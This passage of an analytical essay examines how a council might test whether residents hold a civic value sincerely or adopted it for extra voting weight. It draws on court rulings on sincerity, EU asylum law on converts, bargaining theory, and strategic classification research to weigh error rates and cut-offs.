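Someone who copied the value from a successful neighbour is neither a strategic adopter nor, by the strict definition, sincere. She would not hold the value without the reward, but she never sought the reward. Flagging her is not technically a false positive, so f does not count her. A council that objects to people changing their values for influence has no complaint against her, but it will still take away her weight.

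### A narrower test

To avoid flagging her, the council would have to ask how the reward affected the resident. Three questions would do it.

1. Did the resident know about the reward before starting to take up the value?
2. Did the prospect of the reward lead him to do something that he expected to change his values, such as joining the volunteers?
3. Did what he did help to bring the change about?

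The narrower test flags a resident only if the answer to all three questions is yes. Cultivating the value on purpose is not enough, since Bowles's music lover does that too. This table compares the test's results with the original test's, assuming both work perfectly.

| Resident | Original test | Narrower test |
|---|---|---|
| Came to care through a job in the parks department | Cleared | Cleared |
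| Copied the value from a neighbour who did well out of the reward | Flagged | Cleared |
| Adopted it for the weight, but a friend would have persuaded him by June anyway | Cleared | Flagged |
| Adopted it for the weight, and would not hold it otherwise | Flagged | Flagged |

The narrower test fits the council's objection better in both rows where the verdicts differ. In practice it may catch fewer adopters, because the second question is about the resident's past state of mind, and the main evidence for that is his own account. The first question is much easier to answer, and the answer alone would clear a parks employee who cared about the common before the council announced anything.

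### Thirty residents who bear most of the mistakes

Suppose that 30 of the 150 sincere holders came to care about the common through the community garden, and that the other 120 have known it for most of their lives. The test wrongly flags each gardener with probability 0.4 and each of the others with probability 0.025, so it flags 12 gardeners and 3 others. The total is still 15 and the average f is still 0.1, but the gardeners, who are a fifth of the sincere holders, account for four fifths of the mistakes. A gardener is sixteen times as likely as one of the others to lose her extra weight.

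This also reduces the gardeners' influence as a group. Before the test, they held 30 of the 150 sincere extra units, or 20 percent. If the council excludes flagged preferences, they keep 18 of 135, or 13 percent. That matters when, for example, the gardeners want a bus stop and long-standing residents want parking.

A flag on a gardener is also much weaker evidence than the average suggests. Suppose adopters are spread in the same proportions, with 10 in the garden and 40 elsewhere, and the test catches 80 percent of them in both places. In the garden it flags 8 adopters and 12 sincere people, so 60 percent of its flags are mistakes. Elsewhere it flags 32 adopters and 3 sincere people, so about 9 percent are mistakes.

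### Why leniency invites imitation

On these figures, the council should apparently stop excluding gardeners. If it did, it would leave 10 adopters in the garden with extra weight, miss another 8 elsewhere, and wrongly exclude 3 people. The total would be 21 misplaced units, compared with 25 if it excludes everyone it flags.

But this holds only while people don't join the garden to get the exemption. Suppose an adopter would gain 10 from the extra weight and lose 3 by changing his values. Under the ordinary test, he keeps the weight with probability 0.2, so his expected gain is only 2 and he leaves his values alone. If gardeners are exempt, he can adopt the value, join the garden, and keep the full 10. Let m be what he loses through the effort of passing as a typical gardener. The change now benefits him whenever m is less than 7, and he would probably lose less than that by spending a few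 Saturday mornings gardening. Five such people are enough to wipe out the benefit of the exemption, because they raise the number of misplaced units from 21 to 26.

A partial concession has the same effect on a smaller scale. If the council asks for stronger evidence before flagging a gardener, it will wrongly flag fewer of them, but it will also catch fewer adopters there. Call the detection rate among gardeners d_m. Somebody who has decided to adopt the value will gain by joining the garden if

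m < (d − d_m)g.

The gain from imitation therefore grows with the gap between the two detection rates. Imitation also harms the gardeners, because it gives the rest of the town more reason to distrust all of them. If 20 more adopters join the 10 already there, half of the 60 gardeners will be adopters.

The council could tie its leniency to something newcomers can't copy, such as already having a plot in the garden when the announcement is made. That would protect the existing gardeners but not someone who sincerely takes up gardening next year. Marks of membership can also be less fixed than they look. In colonial Punjab, for example, people changed their declared caste.

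### What courts ask about sincerity

Courts have long experience in deciding whether people really hold the beliefs they claim. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the government prosecuted the leaders of a religious movement called "I AM" for fraud. They had collected money by post while claiming, among other things, the power to heal. The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed their claims, not whether the claims were true. The Supreme Court agreed that the jury could not judge the truth of religious doctrines.

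Justice Robert Jackson dissented, partly because he doubted that jurors could keep the two questions apart. He thought people who find a belief incredible will struggle to accept that anyone holds it. If he was right, a panel that judges sincerity will more often wrongly judge people with unfamiliar beliefs to be insincere, even if it follows its instructions. A panel of long-standing residents, for example, might struggle to see why someone who has never lived near grass would suddenly care about it.

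*United States v. Seeger* (1965) concerned men who refused military service but did not hold a conventional belief in God. Congress had exempted those who objected because of their religious training and belief, which it defined by reference to a Supreme Being. The Court read this definition broadly, to include a sincere belief that had a place in the objector's life parallel to that of an orthodox believer's faith in God. Officials were not to judge whether the belief was true, but they still had to decide whether the objector sincerely held it.

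Both cases concern whether a person holds a belief now, so their tests can identify people who are pretending but not people who have sincerely adopted the belief. To identify the second group, an official has to ask where the belief came from and when the person adopted it, and courts have had trouble with both questions.

### Objectors whose beliefs form late

A draft notice may make a man think seriously about killing for the first time, so one who discovers that he is a pacifist on the day it arrives may be sincere, even if he looks like someone who wants to stay at home. In *Ehlert v. United States* (1971), William Ehlert applied for exemption after receiving his notice and said his beliefs had taken shape only then. Once a notice had gone out, the regulations let a local draft board reopen a case only if the man's status had changed through circumstances beyond his control. The Supreme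 Court accepted the government's view that a late change of conscience did not qualify, on the understanding that an objector could make his claim to the Army after induction.

That arrangement delayed the decision on whether he was sincere, without assuming he was or wasn't. It also exposed him to the Army in the meantime, which would bother a sincere pacifist more than most people.

The date of an objection matters differently once the applicant is in uniform. The American armed forces have generally rejected a claim if the applicant held the objection before he entered the service and failed to raise it then, but they have considered beliefs that became fixed afterwards. Ehlert's claim was inadmissible before induction because his objection was new, whereas a serving soldier may have to prove that his objection is new. The date of a belief is weak evidence unless one knows what the applicant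 had to gain at the time and what else was happening to him.

### Converts who apply for asylum

Asylum officials face a similar problem when someone converts to another religion after leaving home and then fears persecution for it. The conversion may bring a large reward because it can decide whether he is allowed to stay. But migration also changes a person's friends, surroundings and freedom to worship, any of which might lead to a sincere conversion.

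*Bundesamt für Fremdenwesen und Asyl contre JF* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in Case C-222/22, describes one such case. JF, an Iranian driving instructor, applied for protection in Austria in 2015. He said that the Iranian secret services had questioned him and that he had got into trouble as a student for criticising a Muslim preacher. The Austrian asylum office did not believe him, and a court dismissed his appeal in 2018. In 2019 he applied again, saying that he had become a Christian and feared persecution in Iran.

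This time the office found that he had converted out of inner conviction, actively practised his faith, and would risk persecution in Iran. It still refused him refugee status. Under Austrian law, a repeat applicant who had created the risk by his own decision normally could not be recognised as a refugee, unless the risk came from lawful activities that expressed and continued a conviction he had already held in his country of origin. JF's Christianity was new, so he got only subsidiary protection, a status that gives a temporary right to stay to people who face serious harm but do not qualify as refugees.

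The continuity requirement is a kind of test for strategic acquisition. It may work tolerably for a lifelong dissident who goes on protesting abroad. But it wrongly flags every sincere person whose conviction first formed after he left, because no evidence about his motives can change the result. The Austrian office had already found JF sincere, but the rule made it treat him as if he were not.

The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the requirement in February 2024. According to its press release, *An asylum application based on a religious conversion* (2024), EU law does not allow states to presume that such applications are abusive, and officials must assess each one individually. If an applicant credibly shows that he converted out of inner conviction and actively practises the religion, that rules out abuse, and he must receive refugee status if he meets the other conditions.

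The ruling protects people like JF, but it doesn't settle the hardest case, that of an applicant who starts going to church because he has heard that converts can stay, and who comes to believe after a year of services and friendships. His baptism may then express a real conviction. He is the closest counterpart in asylum law to the council's adopter. He would probably pass under the Court's approach if officials looked at his faith when he converted and not at why he first went to church.

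If officials find abuse, the Court allowed states to refuse refugee status under EU law even when the applicant's fear of persecution is justified. But he remains a refugee under the 1951 Geneva Convention, and the state may not send him back to a place where his life or freedom would be in danger. This protection limits the harm to a sincere convert whom an official wrongly judges to be a fraud.

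Raimondo and Rizzuto (2024), in *With or without prejudice to the Geneva Convention*, think the Court should not have considered good faith at all. The Convention protects people in danger, they argue, and does not require that they came to be in danger innocently. Officials should judge whether an applicant's story and fear are credible, and then consider what would happen to him on his return. In their view, it would not matter whether JF converted from belief or with abusive intent.

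Raimondo and Rizzuto's argument is persuasive for asylum because persecutors may not care about the convert's motives either. It applies only partly to the council, since a resident who loses the extra vote is not in danger. But if the council wants to reward people for the good their concern does, it could still follow Raimondo and Rizzuto and look only at the consequences, since adopters pick up litter as well as anyone else. If it wants evidence of what residents cared about before it intervened, it has to ask how they came to care.

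### The European rules since June 2026

The Court was interpreting a 2011 directive, which a new regulation has since replaced. The relevant article, in the chapter *Assessment of Applications for International Protection*, let states decide that a repeat applicant would not normally get refugee status if the risk arose from circumstances "created by his or her own decision". That phrase describes JF and would describe almost any convert.

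The new wording, in Article 5 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1347 (reproduced by Lexaris), allows officials to refuse protection if the applicant created the circumstances "for the sole or main purpose of creating the necessary conditions for applying". They must still respect the Geneva Convention, the European Convention on Human Rights and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Regulation does not bind Denmark. A corrigendum, the Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1347 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), moved the starting date from 1 July to 12 June 2026. On that day the EU's asylum agency announced that the wider package of asylum laws had begun to apply (EUAA, 2026).

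This is close to the narrower test, because it depends on why someone acted. In principle, it doesn't count against a sincere convert who would have remained a Muslim in Iran. The new wording is harsher in other ways, though. The old provision applied only to repeat applications and only to refugee status. Under the new one, officials can also apply the test to a first application and refuse the subsidiary protection that Austria gave JF.

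"Sole or main purpose" also treats mixed motives differently from a test of counterfactual dependence. Someone might go to a church mostly out of curiosity, but not have gone at all without the prospect of a permit. His faith depends on the permit, yet the Regulation's wording does not cover him because the permit was not his main purpose. The wording does cover an applicant who went mainly for the permit, even if his wife would have persuaded him to go anyway and his faith therefore does not depend on it. A council that borrowed this phrase would have to decide whether it cares more about residents' motives or about whether the reward made the difference.

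Continuity still matters. The Regulation singles out activities that continue convictions from the country of origin as grounds for a well-founded fear. Officials also consider when an applicant applied in deciding whether he is generally credible. Neither is an automatic bar like Austria's, but both favor people with an early record over those whose beliefs formed late. They may also tempt some applicants to invent an early interest in Christianity, much as an adopter might join the community garden.

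### How much officials disagree

It is easier to measure whether officials agree with each other than how often they misjudge converts, because measuring misjudgments would require an independent record of who was sincere. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) compared decisions by American asylum officers and immigration judges. In the Miami immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent.

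If the two judges saw similar cases, these figures put a lower limit on their mistakes. Suppose that half of the applicants deserved asylum. The stricter judge then wrongly refused at least 45 percent of those who came before her, and the more generous judge wrongly accepted at least 38 percent. Whatever share deserved asylum, the two error rates would add up to at least 83 percent, so at least one of the judges must have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten.

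This pair is extreme, and the cases covered asylum claims of every kind, most of which depend on events and dangers as well as on belief. The figures show how much f can vary with who applies the test, but not how often a council would misjudge its residents. If one panel flags 5 percent of sincere gardeners and another flags 75 percent, the average is 0.4, as in the example, but a gardener's chance of keeping her weight depends mostly on which panel she gets.

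## Exclusion above a threshold of suspicion

Panels would disagree less if the council fixed in advance how strong the evidence has to be and what happens to a resident who fails the test. Exclusion above a threshold is the simplest policy of that kind. The value gets no extra weight if the probability that someone adopted it for influence is above a cut-off, and it counts in full otherwise.

### Dropping the preference, the person or the change

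"Exclusion" can mean several policies. The mildest is to drop the preference. A flagged resident loses the extra unit he got for caring about the common but can still cast his ordinary vote as he likes.

A council could instead drop the person, by taking away the ordinary vote as well. This deters adopters much more. Suppose the extra unit and the ordinary vote are each worth 10 to a would-be adopter, and the test catches 80 percent of adopters. If the council drops only the preference, he has a one-in-five chance of gaining 10, which is worth 2 on average. If it drops the person, he also has a four-in-five chance of losing 10, so he ends up 6 worse off on average, even if changing his values is no burden to him.

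But the fifteen sincere holders whom the test flags by mistake then also lose their say on schools and bus fares, where nobody suspected them of anything. Some sincere people would also have a reason to hide their concern. A resident who, like the community gardeners, has a 40 percent risk of a false flag would do better to keep quiet if his ordinary vote is worth more than one and a half times the extra unit. Harsanyi excluded spiteful preferences but kept the spiteful person in the moral community, and it would be odd to treat someone who now cares about the common more harshly.

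Reversion replaces the flagged preference with the person's earlier one. If an adopter used to want the common paved for parking, the council counts his ordinary vote for paving, whatever he writes on the ballot. The table shows what he contributes to the paving vote.

| Treatment | Units for keeping the common | Units for paving it |
|---|---|---|
| Count the new preference in full | 2 | 0 |
| Drop the preference | 1 | 0 |
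| Drop the person | 0 | 0 |
| Revert to the old preference | 0 | 1 |

### Bargaining with someone's earlier self

The argument for reversion comes from bargaining. *Abadarian Trades* (Udell, 2022) considers how two traders should split the gains from a deal when they may disagree about what is fair. It proposes always accepting fair offers and accepting unfair ones only some of the time, so that nobody can expect to gain by making an unfair offer. In an example from Tom Shlomi, a commenter on the post, a fair deal would give each trader $10, but one of them proposes a deal that gives her $15 and the other $4. The other should accept with a probability just under two thirds, so that the proposer gets slightly less than $10 on average.

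To do this, a trader has to know what the other side wants. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, asked whether someone could exploit the method by choosing a convenient utility function. Shlomi answered that if an agent has really changed its utility function, the other side should bargain with it as though it still had the original one. Likewise, the other side should treat an agent built to bargain for someone as though it had its creator's utility function.

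His two suggestions can be combined in the earlier example of the agent that made itself loathe any share of $100 below $80. It originally just wanted money, so a fair split is still $50 each. It would now refuse $50, but the other agent can accept a split that gives it $80 slightly less than five times in eight. The modified agent then gets just under $50 on average, so by its original preferences it gained nothing from the change. But both agents get nothing slightly more than three times in eight. A council avoids that problem because a resident can't block a vote by walking away.

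Kokotajlo wondered whether any problem would remain if the agents could read each other's minds. Shlomi thought one would, because an agent could still change itself strategically, but he expected bargaining to go well if agents could also see each other's histories. Kokotajlo then described a French and a Russian AI that could each reconstruct how the other came to be, including its earlier versions. A town council has no such record. Shlomi considered uncertainty about how an agent's values have changed an important open problem.

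Reverting to earlier preferences is risky when the test may flag sincere people. A woman who has always loved the common has no earlier preference, so if the test flags her, the council has to invent one. A gardener may have an earlier preference, but it dates from before she knew the place. If she once favored paving, the council would turn her two units for the common into one against it, a much worse mistake than removing her extra unit.

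Reversion also deters adopters less than dropping the preference does. An adopter will later vote against his old interests, and reversion prevents some of that loss. Suppose he values the extra weight at 10, and loses 1 from the evenings with the volunteers and 2 from the future votes. If the council drops flagged preferences, he gains 2 on average and loses 3, so he keeps his old values. If the council reverts them, it counts his votes the old way 80 percent of the time, which reduces his average loss from the future votes to 0.4. He then gains 2 and loses 1.4, so he is better off changing his values.

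### People who came to care before they joined

Looking back to an earlier self can also help someone whose values have changed. People disagreed about this in the comments on Abram Demski's essay on combining people's preferences. Habryka (2020), in *Comparing Utilities*, recommended the essay as a short summary of bargaining theory and public choice theory.

Demski imagined a coalition that decides by averaging its members' utility functions with equal weights, and recalculates the average each time somebody joins. Suppose nine members all want the same things and a tenth person joins. Her own wishes make up a tenth of the new average if she cares only about them, but only a twentieth if she already cared about the others' wishes as much as her own. Demski objected that this punishes her for having come to care about the others. He wanted rules that are fair to the agent that existed "before"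 altruism and chose to take on everyone else's concerns.

A commenter thought the smaller share was correct. If someone wants what the others want, serving them already satisfies part of her preferences, so the coalition should give less weight to the rest. The commenter agreed that it makes sense to reward someone who decides to care about the coalition for strategic reasons, but not someone who values it for its own sake. On this view, a coalition should count what people would want after ideal reflection, and a strategic change of values shouldn't alter that.

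Averaging present values equally reduces the newcomer's influence, and reversion would restore it by raising her share from a twentieth to a tenth. By contrast, the council's adopter gets extra weight from his new concern, and reversion takes that weight away. Both results follow from treating the earlier self as the one with a claim to fair treatment.

That is plausible for an agent that chose its new values as a negotiating move, but much less so for the parks employee who came to love the common through her job. She would hardly feel fairly treated if the council told her it was protecting the person she used to be. Any test will flag some people like her, so dropping the preference is the safer policy, and from here on "exclusion" means only that.

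### When exclusion deters

Under exclusion, an adopter loses c whether or not the test flags him and gains g only if it misses him, so his expected net gain is (1 − d)g − c. He expects a net loss when (1 − d)g is below c, so the council needs a detection rate d above 1 − c/g. If g is 10 and c is 3, the test has to catch more than 70 percent of adopters. If the council doubles the reward and g rises to 20, the test has to catch more than 85 percent.

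The condition concerns one person's choice, made in advance. It assumes he knows roughly how good the test is, believes the council will act on it, and cares only about his average result. A resident who dislikes risk would need a larger gain to change his preferences, since he is certain to incur c and might get nothing for it. The condition also doesn't cover people who changed their preferences before the council introduced the test, since they have already incurred c.

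### What speaks for exclusion

Exclusion removes only the extra influence that the rule gave the adopter. A flagged adopter ends up with one vote, the same as a neighbor who considered changing his values for influence and decided not to. It would be hard to explain to that neighbor why an adopter the council had identified should still have more say than he does.

Exclusion also prevents adopters from winning by numbers. If 500 people adopt the value and the test flags 400 of them, those 400 add no weight to it. Exclusion therefore deters adopters better than giving flagged preferences a weight between 0 and 1, which would leave adopters something to gain even when the test flags them.

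A statistical argument also supports using a threshold. If the harm from an error is proportional to the misplaced weight, the expected harm from a suspect preference rises or falls in a straight line as its weight goes from 0 to 1, so it is lowest at either 0 or 1. The council should therefore either exclude the preference or count it in full, depending on how likely it is to be strategic.

### Deriving the cut-off

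Let q be the probability that a particular resident adopted the value for influence, given everything the council knows about him. Let C_fp be the harm from wrongly excluding a sincere holder and C_fn the harm from letting an adopter keep his extra weight.

If the council excludes the resident, it makes a mistake only if he is sincere, so the expected cost is (1 − q)C_fp. If it counts his preference in full, the expected cost is qC_fn. Exclusion is better when

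qC_fn > (1 − q)C_fp,

which rearranges to

q > C_fp / (C_fp + C_fn).

If a false positive and a false negative are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent. If a false positive is twice as bad, the cut-off is 67 percent, and if it is ten times as bad, 91 percent. In the main example, a flag gives a probability of 73 percent, which is above the cut-off as long as a false positive is less than about 2.7 times as bad as a false negative.

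Because the formula sets a level of probability, the same evidence can justify exclusion in one town but not in another. Suppose 40 percent of adopters took up the cause within a month of the announcement, compared with 10 percent of sincere holders. Joining in that month then multiplies the odds that someone is an adopter by four. In a town with 50 adopters and 150 sincere holders, the odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, a probability of 57 percent. In a town with only 10 adopters and the same 150 sincere holders, they rise from 1:15 to 4:15, a probability of 21 percent. A 50 percent cut-off would therefore justify excluding everyone who joined that month in the first town, but not in the second.

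### A strict and a lenient cut-off

The council can often reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose its usual cut-off gives d = 0.8 and f = 0.1, and one that requires stronger evidence before flagging anyone gives d = 0.5 and f = 0.02.

| | Strict cut-off | Lenient cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters flagged, out of 50 | 40 | 25 |
| Sincere holders flagged, out of 150 | 15 | 3 |
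| Share of flags that are mistakes | 27% | 11% |
| Adopters missed | 10 | 25 |
| Misplaced units | 25 | 28 |
| Adopter's expected gain, before the cost of changing | 0.2g | 0.5g |

If both errors are equally bad, the strict cut-off is slightly better. The lenient one wrongly excludes 12 fewer sincere holders but misses 15 more adopters, so it is better only if wrongly excluding a sincere holder is more than 1.25 times (15/12) as bad as missing an adopter.

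The formula gives the same answer for just the 27 residents whom the strict cut-off flags and the lenient one doesn't. Fifteen of them, or 56 percent, are adopters. When a false positive is 1.25 times as bad as a false negative, the formula's cut-off is also 56 percent. Of all the strict cut-off's flags, 73 percent are correct, but this doesn't justify using it, because the lenient cut-off would also catch most of those adopters.

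These calculations hold the number of adopters at 50. But the lenient cut-off raises an adopter's expected gain from 0.2g to 0.5g, so more people will adopt the value if they know about the cut-off in advance. Suppose 50 residents would adopt it without a test, and 10 of them would gain more than five times what they would lose. Those 10 adopt the value under either cut-off. The strict cut-off deters the other 40, while the lenient one deters only those who would gain less than twice what they would lose.

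The result depends on how many people fall between those two ratios. If 34 do, the lenient cut-off leads to 44 adopters and misses 22, while the strict one leads to 10 and misses 2. The lenient cut-off still avoids excluding 12 sincere holders, but it misses 20 more adopters, so it is better only if a false positive is at least 1.67 times as bad as a false negative. If only 14 people fall between the ratios, the lenient cut-off leads to 24 adopters and misses 12, so it is better if a false positive is at least 0.83 times as bad as a false negative.

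Accounting for incentives can favor either the strict cut-off or the lenient one. The strict one deters more people from adopting preferences for influence, but both deter those with little to gain, so fewer adopters are left for the strict one to catch. To tell which is better, a council would need to know how strongly its residents are tempted, and it probably knows little about this.

### The temptation to stop enforcing

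Suppose exclusion deters so well that nobody adopts the value for influence any more. The test still flags 15 people, all of them sincere. Excluding them doesn't improve any decision, and the residents the council wanted to deter have already decided not to change their values. The council would do better today to let all 15 keep their weight. But if it does, other residents will notice, and they will again be able to gain influence by adopting the value.

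The cut-off formula makes the temptation worse. As adopters become rarer, q falls for everyone, and the council needs more evidence to exclude anybody. When no adopters are left, q is zero and no one is excluded under the formula. A council that applies the formula case by case will therefore stop enforcing the policy once it is working.

Game theorists call this kind of conflict an inspection game. Suppose that 50 residents could each gain 10 by adopting the value but would lose 3 by changing, and that both errors are equally bad. If the council decides each case by what is best at the time, the outcome is stable only when neither side has a reason to act differently. This requires about 19 adopters, because a flag is then as likely to be wrong as right, and the council does equally well by excluding people or leaving them alone. It also requires the council to exclude seven out of every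 eight people it flags. An adopter then keeps his weight with probability 0.3, so his expected gain of 3 equals his loss from changing.

On average, this leaves about 19 misplaced units. If the council could bind itself to exclude everyone it flags, nobody would adopt the value, and only 15 units would be misplaced. It might do this by writing the cut-off into the town's charter or giving the decision to officials with no discretion. But to influence others, it would be binding itself to exclude fifteen people who it knows are probably all sincere. That is easier to defend if they lose only a bonus and nobody else learns about it than if the town regards a flag as proof of scheming.

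### Standards of proof that shape conduct

The legal economist Louis Kaplow raised a related problem for courts in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (2011). American civil courts usually find against a defendant if the claim is more likely than not to be true. Kaplow argued that this is the wrong test if the law's purpose is to influence behavior. A lower standard of proof deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless and useful acts by people who fear being wrongly held liable. The best standard balances those effects, and there is no reason it should be 50 percent or any other fixed probability.

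In the town, some people stay away from the common for fear of looking like schemers, which is chilled conduct. The council never tests them, so neither error rate includes them. In the case where the strict cut-off misses 20 fewer adopters than the lenient one, it may also deter 10 people who would have become sincere supporters. If losing each of them is as bad as missing one adopter, the strict cut-off's advantage shrinks from 20 to 10. The lenient cut-off is then better if a false positive is more than 0.83 times as bad as a false negative, instead of more than 1.67 times.

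The cut-off also affects whether people who already hold the value hide it to protect their reputation. Under the strict cut-off (f = 0.1), someone will stay quiet only if being flagged would hurt them more than nine times as much as the extra unit is worth to them. Under the lenient one (f = 0.02), the ratio has to exceed 49. Someone with a ratio of 20 would therefore speak up under the lenient cut-off but not the strict one.

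Kaplow's argument applies here if residents know roughly where the cut-off is and respond to it. But the harmful acts he considers are only harmful, whereas someone who adopts a preference to gain influence does come to care about the common and may look after it. Deterring such people also gives up that benefit, which is a further reason for leniency if the council wants the common looked after.

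### Adopters who learn to pass

So far, the test has caught a fixed share of adopters at each cut-off. But anyone who expects the test will try to look sincere. If the council asks how long a resident has cared about the common, he can find an old photograph of himself there. If it asks what he does where nobody rewards him, he can send a small donation to a woodland trust in another county.

Suppose this kind of preparation cuts an adopter's risk of being flagged from 80 percent to 50 percent. If the extra weight is worth 10 to him, he gains 3 on average by preparing, so he will prepare whenever the burden of doing so is less than 3. Preparation can also make changing his values worthwhile for someone the test would otherwise have deterred. If the change itself sets him back 3, he can expect to lose 1 overall without preparation and to gain 2 with it, minus the burden of preparing.

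If all 50 adopters prepare, the test flags only 25 of them and still flags 15 sincere holders, so misplaced units rise from 25 to 40. The council may then accept weaker evidence in order to catch 40 adopters again. If that raises the false-positive rate to 0.3, the council wrongly excludes 45 sincere people and misses 10 adopters. That makes 55 misplaced units, more than the 50 it would have had without any test.

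Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun's *Testing under Information Manipulation* examines where a decision-maker should set the standard when people manipulate the evidence. One example is the psychological testing of airline pilots, who can answer in ways that hide their problems. In the model, a manager tests a job candidate who may be fit or unfit for the work. The manager first announces a pass mark. Fit and unfit candidates can both then work to improve their scores, and the manager can't see how hard they try.

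If nobody manipulated the scores, the manager would choose the pass mark much as the council sets its cut-off, by comparing the expected losses from the two errors. Because candidates respond to the pass mark, a different mark is often better. The manager would usually like to abandon that mark after seeing a score, so this model has the same enforcement problem as the council's.

Whether the pass mark should be higher or lower depends on who manipulates the evidence and on how common unfit candidates are. When unfit candidates' faking matters more than fit candidates' efforts to show their quality, the manager should be more lenient than the simple comparison of losses suggests if most candidates are very likely to be fit, and harsher if most are very likely to be unfit. This is because raising a low pass mark a little gives an unfit candidate more reason to fake, since he can still hope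 to reach it, while raising a high one makes him more likely to give up. Both recommendations reverse when fit candidates' efforts matter more.

Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun see a possible case of useful leniency in American drug regulation. The Food and Drug Administration gives some drugs a "breakthrough" designation based on promising early results, and has approved a number of them even though later trials showed limited efficacy.

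Three quarters of the holders in the town are sincere, so if faking by adopters is the main problem, the model may imply a more lenient cut-off than the formula gives. The comparison with job candidates is fairly close in one way, since collecting old photographs doesn't change why a resident took up the cause, just as faking a score doesn't make a pilot fit. But the model assumes a fixed number of unfit candidates, whereas the council's cut-off affects how many people become adopters. A more lenient cut-off might reduce faking by existing adopters but attract new ones.

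Whether faking calls for a harsher or more lenient standard also depends on the details of the model, so a council can't simply look up the answer. According to Martinez-Gorricho and Oyarzun, a 2019 study of a similar problem by Cunningham and Moreno de Barreda found that a decision-maker who can commit to a standard should always make it harsher. Mungan and Samuel found in the same year that harsh standards deter crime when guilty people imitate innocent ones.

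### Who pays for a stricter cut-off

Computer scientists call this problem *strategic classification*. The standard model comes from a 2016 paper of that name by Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters. One side publishes a rule for sorting people, and the people then change their features to get a better result, which takes money or effort. For example, the number of books in a family's home may predict how well a child will do at school, but if schools chose pupils that way, parents would buy more books to get their children admitted. The rule's designer therefore has to plan for the features people will have after seeing the rule.

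Suppose the council scores every holder's record of commitment from 0 to 10 and excludes anyone below a pass mark. Before anyone responds to the rule, adopters score 3, sincere latecomers such as the community gardeners score 5, and long-standing holders score 8. The extra unit is worth 10 to everyone, and raising one's score by a point takes time and trouble valued at 2. The table shows how much time and trouble each person would need to pass.

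| Pass mark | Adopter | Sincere latecomer | Long-standing holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 12 | 8 | 2 |

With a pass mark of 4, every adopter spends 2 and passes, although the mark would separate the groups perfectly if nobody responded to it. To keep out people who have already adopted the value, the council has to raise the mark to 9, at which an adopter would have to spend more than passing is worth. The council then makes no errors, but 30 latecomers spend 8 each and 120 long-standing holders spend 2 each, a total of 480. The latecomers are only a fifth of the sincere holders but bear half of this total.

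Smitha Milli, John Miller, Anca Dragan and Moritz Hardt studied costs of this kind in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2019). They call what people who deserve a favorable decision must spend to get one the *social burden*. In their model, an institution that becomes more accurate by accounting for manipulation also increases this burden, which can fall more heavily on a disadvantaged group. The council's error rates don't reflect the burden, because a sincere resident who spends 8 and passes counts as a success.

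Announcing the pass mark before people change their values can reduce the burden. Suppose a would-be adopter has to spend 3 to change his values. At a pass mark of 7, he would have to spend another 8 to pass, or 11 in total, to gain 10, so he doesn't start. Each latecomer spends only 4 and long-standing holders spend nothing, so the total burden falls from 480 to 120. The lower mark wouldn't keep out someone who had already changed, since he would have to spend only 8 more to gain 10. A council that introduces its test late therefore has to demand more from sincere people.

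These figures assume that everyone finds it equally hard to gain a point. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, by Lily Hu, Nicole Immorlica and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, also from 2019, drops that assumption. When one group finds it harder to adapt, the designer's best rule wrongly rejects some of its members and wrongly admits some members of the other group.

The same can happen in the town. At a pass mark of 7, a gardener who works nights might need 6 units of effort per point, or 12 in total, to keep extra weight worth 10 units to her, so she gives it up. A retired adopter with time to spare might need only 1 unit per point. Changing his values and passing the test takes him 7 units in total, so he does both. The test now partly measures how much free time people have.

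Helping people with the cost may not solve this. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan found cases in which a subsidy for the disadvantaged group benefited the designer but left both groups worse off. If a council helped gardeners document their work, it might respond to their better records by raising the pass mark, and the gardeners could end up spending more than before.

Secrecy might help instead, since a resident can't prepare for questions he doesn't expect. The council could still deter people by announcing how many adopters it thinks the test catches, without revealing what the test looks for. But residents who have taken the test will talk about it, and the adopters with the most friends will hear first. A gardener whose preference loses its weight under a secret test also can't know which evidence counted against her.

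## Counting suspected preferences at reduced weight

Exclusion treats a preference that is probably strategic as if it were certainly strategic. It takes the whole extra unit from all 55 flagged residents, including the 15 who are sincere. Down-weighting lets each flagged resident keep a fraction w of that unit. A council might choose w to make its count more accurate or to discourage people from adopting the value to gain influence, and these aims usually lead to different fractions.

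### Weighting by the chance of sincerity

For accuracy, the council could weight each preference by the probability that it is sincere. A flagged resident is sincere with probability 15/55, so her concern for the common counts for 0.27 of a unit. The test also misses ten adopters, so an unflagged resident is sincere with probability 135/145 and her concern counts for 0.93.

The total extra weight is then 55 × 15/55 + 145 × 135/145 = 150, the true number of sincere holders. The two match because adding up everyone's probability of being sincere always gives the expected number of sincere people. Exclusion gives 145, but the difference of five units matters only in a very close vote about the common. The total also doesn't show who holds the weight.

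| | No test | Exclusion | Probability weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra weight of sincere holders (ideally 150) | 150 | 135 | 130 |
| Extra weight of adopters (ideally 0) | 50 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 145 | 150 |
| Misplaced units | 50 | 25 | 40 |

Probability weights give the correct total because the 20 units that sincere people lose go to adopters. In a vote on parking, adopters have twice the extra weight they would have under exclusion. Legal scholars have found the same problem in setting damages. Fisher (2012), in *Conviction Without Conviction*, reports David Kaye's 1982 argument that awarding all or nothing minimises the total cost of errors, while scaling the award to the probability of liability increases it.

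Probability weights are best only if large errors are more than proportionally bad. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the misplaced weight, so that losing a whole unit is four times as bad as losing half of one. If a resident is an adopter with probability q, the expected harm from giving her weight w is

qw² + (1 − q)(1 − w)²,

which is lowest when w = 1 − q, the probability that she is sincere. Measured this way, the harm is 25 under exclusion and 20 under probability weights. Nearly all of the improvement comes from the flagged residents. If the council leaves everyone else at full weight, the harm is 21, so there is little reason to shave 7 percent off the extra unit of 135 sincere people whom the test has cleared.

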